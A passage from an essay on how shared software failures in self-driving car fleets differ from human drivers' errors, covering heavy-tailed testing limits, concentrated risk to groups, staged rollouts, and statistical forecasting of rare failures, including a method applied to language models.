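Koopman's heavy-tail argument concerns all the cues other than yellow clothing. In a heavy-tailed distribution, events that are each very rare make up a large part of the total. In slides from 2018, Koopman compares two hypothetical cases, each with one unsafe surprise per million miles. A company test-drives a billion miles and fixes every problem it finds.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
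|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Every 100 million miles | Every 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds met during testing | Probably all 100 | About 1,000 |
| Miles per surprise after the repairs | No surprises left | 1.01 million |

The last figure follows from how unlikely the test is to include any particular kind. A kind that occurs once per 100 billion miles has about a 1% chance of occurring in one billion. Roughly 99,000 kinds therefore remain after a thousand successful repairs, and the car is only about 1% safer. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that such a distribution could make it impossible to develop a safe car simply by driving it and fixing each failure.

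A company can get some idea of which case it faces by counting repeats. In the first case, each kind of surprise turns up about ten times during testing. In the second, only about five of the 1,000 surprises repeat an earlier one. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is the share of events so far whose kind has appeared exactly once.

Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide about the real world, and the argument does depend on an unconfirmed assumption. It treats every kind of surprise as needing its own repair. But training a detector on people in clothes of many colours might fix its failures on yellow, orange and purple together.

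People in yellow may be rare in the training data, but a fleet would meet them repeatedly once it drove near roadworks, as in the first case. The school-bus and closed-lane failures recurred in the same way. The heavy-tail argument therefore applies best to odd combinations of circumstances, which seldom recur and so don't burden one group as a failure tied to yellow clothing would.

### What human drivers have in common

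Human drivers share failures too. Most see people in dark clothing poorly at night because human eyes work in much the same way. The correlation between two human drivers' failures is therefore above zero, so the calculation that treats their defects as independent exaggerates the contrast between shared and separate failures.

People have long known that drivers can fail to see someone on the road in poor light, and they have adapted. Road workers wear high-visibility clothing, and cities light their crossings. If a detector misses people in yellow clothing, that clothing endangers the workers who wear it. A new software release can introduce such a weakness overnight, before anyone knows to take precautions against it.

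People also differ in how they respond to something unfamiliar. Koopman recalls seeing a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowing down because the scene felt risky. Koopman then looked more closely, noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs, and worked out that it was straining against a leash not visible from the car. Koopman argues that machine learning tends to be overconfident in cases it has not learned, so a driverless car may carry on when a person would hesitate. This is one anecdote about a driver who did well, and other drivers would have hit the leash, but it illustrates why 4,488 people are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

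### When a fleet is safer overall

A fleet with a shared failure may still hurt far fewer people than human drivers do. Koopman and Widen agree that a computer driver should be at least as safe as a human one, but they don't think this is enough. In one of their hypothetical cases, deaths fall by half, but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They expect the public to reject such an outcome. They say automation might also shift risk to other groups, such as road workers and people in distinctive ethnic clothing.

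A group's share of the people hit can rise even when its risk does not. Suppose human drivers in a city hit 100 pedestrians a year, two of them road workers, and a self-driving fleet that replaced those drivers would hit 20. If two of the 20 were road workers, their share would rise from 2% to 10%, but their risk would be unchanged. If ten were road workers, total harm would fall by 80%, but their risk would rise fivefold. The fairness objection is strong only in the second case. To tell the two cases apart, a regulator needs the human crash rate for each group, not just the total.

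Even in the second situation, stopping the fleet would mean 80 more injured pedestrians a year. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves in support of the opposite view, that companies should deploy automated cars as soon as the cars reduce total harm. But a company can usually restrict its fleet without stopping it. Here, it can keep its cars away from roadworks while it repairs the detector, which preserves most of the benefit. The case for accepting a concentrated risk is much weaker when a restriction like this would remove the risk.

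### Testing one copy and repairing them all

A shared model is easier to test than many separate drivers. By the rule of three, a detector that finds 300 people in yellow without a miss has a miss rate of at most about 1%, and the result holds for every car with the same software and sensors. To show the same for 4,488 separate drivers, examiners would need 300 encounters for each, or about 1.3 million in total. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination in hiring may be easier to detect and remove if all outcomes depend on one algorithm. This advantage applies only to properties that engineers test, and they have to repeat the test whenever relevant software changes.

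A repair also reaches the whole fleet. The defective fleet in the invented example misses about 61 people a day. If the company repairs the defect after 70 days, roughly the time that Waymo's freeway update took, the fleet will have missed about 4,300 people instead of 22,440. Because the defect had a 1% chance of occurring, the expected number falls to 43, compared with 224 for separate drivers whose defects nobody corrects. A single model is then clearly better on average.

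This depends on somebody noticing the misses, most of which leave no trace, and on the repair working. Koopman points out that further training sometimes fails to remove a bad behaviour, and suspects that systems trained as a single network are especially hard to correct. This fits the experiments by Yang and colleagues, in which networks kept a spurious association after the researchers removed the images that caused it.

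Updates also bring new defects. If each release has a 1% chance of introducing such a failure, and each failure lasts 70 days, every release adds 43 expected misses. The yearly total exceeds the separate drivers' 224 with more than five releases a year, and reaches about 516 with monthly releases. Fast repair is therefore an advantage only if the company also keeps bad releases from reaching the whole fleet.

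### What a staged rollout can reveal

A company can release new software to a few cars first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. If 5% of the fleet receives a defective version for four weeks, those cars miss about 86 people in yellow, compared with about 1,730 if the whole fleet had received it.

Companies can also deploy a new kind of vehicle in stages. Edge Case Research's *City Infrastructure for Safe Autonomy* (2017), a proposal to the city of Pittsburgh, describes early deployments with safety operators, detailed maps, and favourable conditions such as closed roads and good weather. A company then moves to harder conditions as its technology improves.

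How much a stage reveals depends on how many relevant encounters the cars have. The next table assumes four weeks of driving, with each car encountering people in yellow ten times a year. If the expected number of misses is $\lambda$, the chance of at least one miss is $1 - e^{-\lambda}$.

| Cars | Encounters in four weeks | Chance of a miss if the cars miss half | Chance of a miss if they miss 1% | Chance if they miss half but the cue is 100 times rarer |
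|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 98% | 7% | 4% |
| 100 | 77 | Over 99.9% | 54% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 769 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| 4,488 | 3,452 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Ten cars are enough to produce a miss if the failure is severe and the cue fairly common. For a much rarer cue, the first miss probably won't come until the fleet has hundreds of cars. The last column also applies to the common cue if the company notices only one miss in a hundred. Then 100 cars would probably reveal nothing in four weeks, and the company would expand the release.

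A company can use fewer cars if it runs them for longer, because 100 cars driving for 40 weeks have as many encounters as 1,000 cars driving for four. Using fewer cars for longer is safer for pedestrians but delays every improvement in the release. Waiting longer doesn't help if the first stage takes place where the cue doesn't occur. Cars confined to dry, quiet streets will meet few people in yellow raincoats or work vests, so the conditions that make an early stage safe also keep this kind of failure from showing up until later.

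### Forecasting failures from a small test

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, is one way to estimate rare failures before a large release. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies it to language models.

Their method needs a measure of how close each test query came to causing a failure. They used the probability $p$ that a query produces the unwanted behaviour, which can be tiny but still informative, and converted it to a score:

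$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries with a score above $\psi$. For many distributions, the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line among the highest scores:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is then

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

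Suppose that the riskiest query in 100 has a failure probability of $10^{-8}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved, and if it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in queries, the probability will be $10^{-2}$ (1%) for the riskiest query in 10,000, 10% for the riskiest in 100,000 and about 32% for the riskiest in a million. A developer could therefore predict a serious failure in deployment from a test that produced no failures.

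In the main tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method based on the bell curve was too low 72% of the time. These results are useful, but the simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, and the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

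Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show why a rare cue is a hard case for this method. They divide the forecast's error, with a positive value meaning that it is too high, into

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} \approx T + C - G$$

$T$ is random noise, and $C$ comes from any bend in a line assumed to be straight. $G$ appears when deployment includes a rare, risky kind of input that the test happened to miss, and it always makes the forecast too low. On real chatbot prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest risk for all eleven language models tested.

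For a pedestrian detector, a comparable score might measure how close the detector came to missing each person. If one pedestrian in 500 wears yellow, a random test set of 500 people has a 37% chance of including nobody in yellow. A line fitted to those scores would then describe only how the detector handles other clothes. If people wear yellow mainly at roadworks and the test drives avoided roadworks, a larger set from those drives would not help either.

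Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its risks are easier to forecast. In a simulated maze with rare traps, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of 14. But their training data included the rare mazes, so a company using this method would already need examples of a cue it had not thought of.

Road-safety researchers use the same statistics to estimate crashes from near misses. They record the time to collision, which is how soon two road users would hit each other if neither changed course, and extend the distribution of the shortest times down to zero. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes studies that did this with data from automated vehicles in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) used Waymo sensor data and produced reasonably precise estimates,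 but some severe near misses fell outside the predicted range.

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so they could give an earlier warning of a shared failure. However, a car that calculates the time to collision from its own detections cannot do so for a person it never detected. If it fails to detect people in yellow clothing, its records would omit the near misses this causes, unless another sensor or a roadside camera had recorded them.
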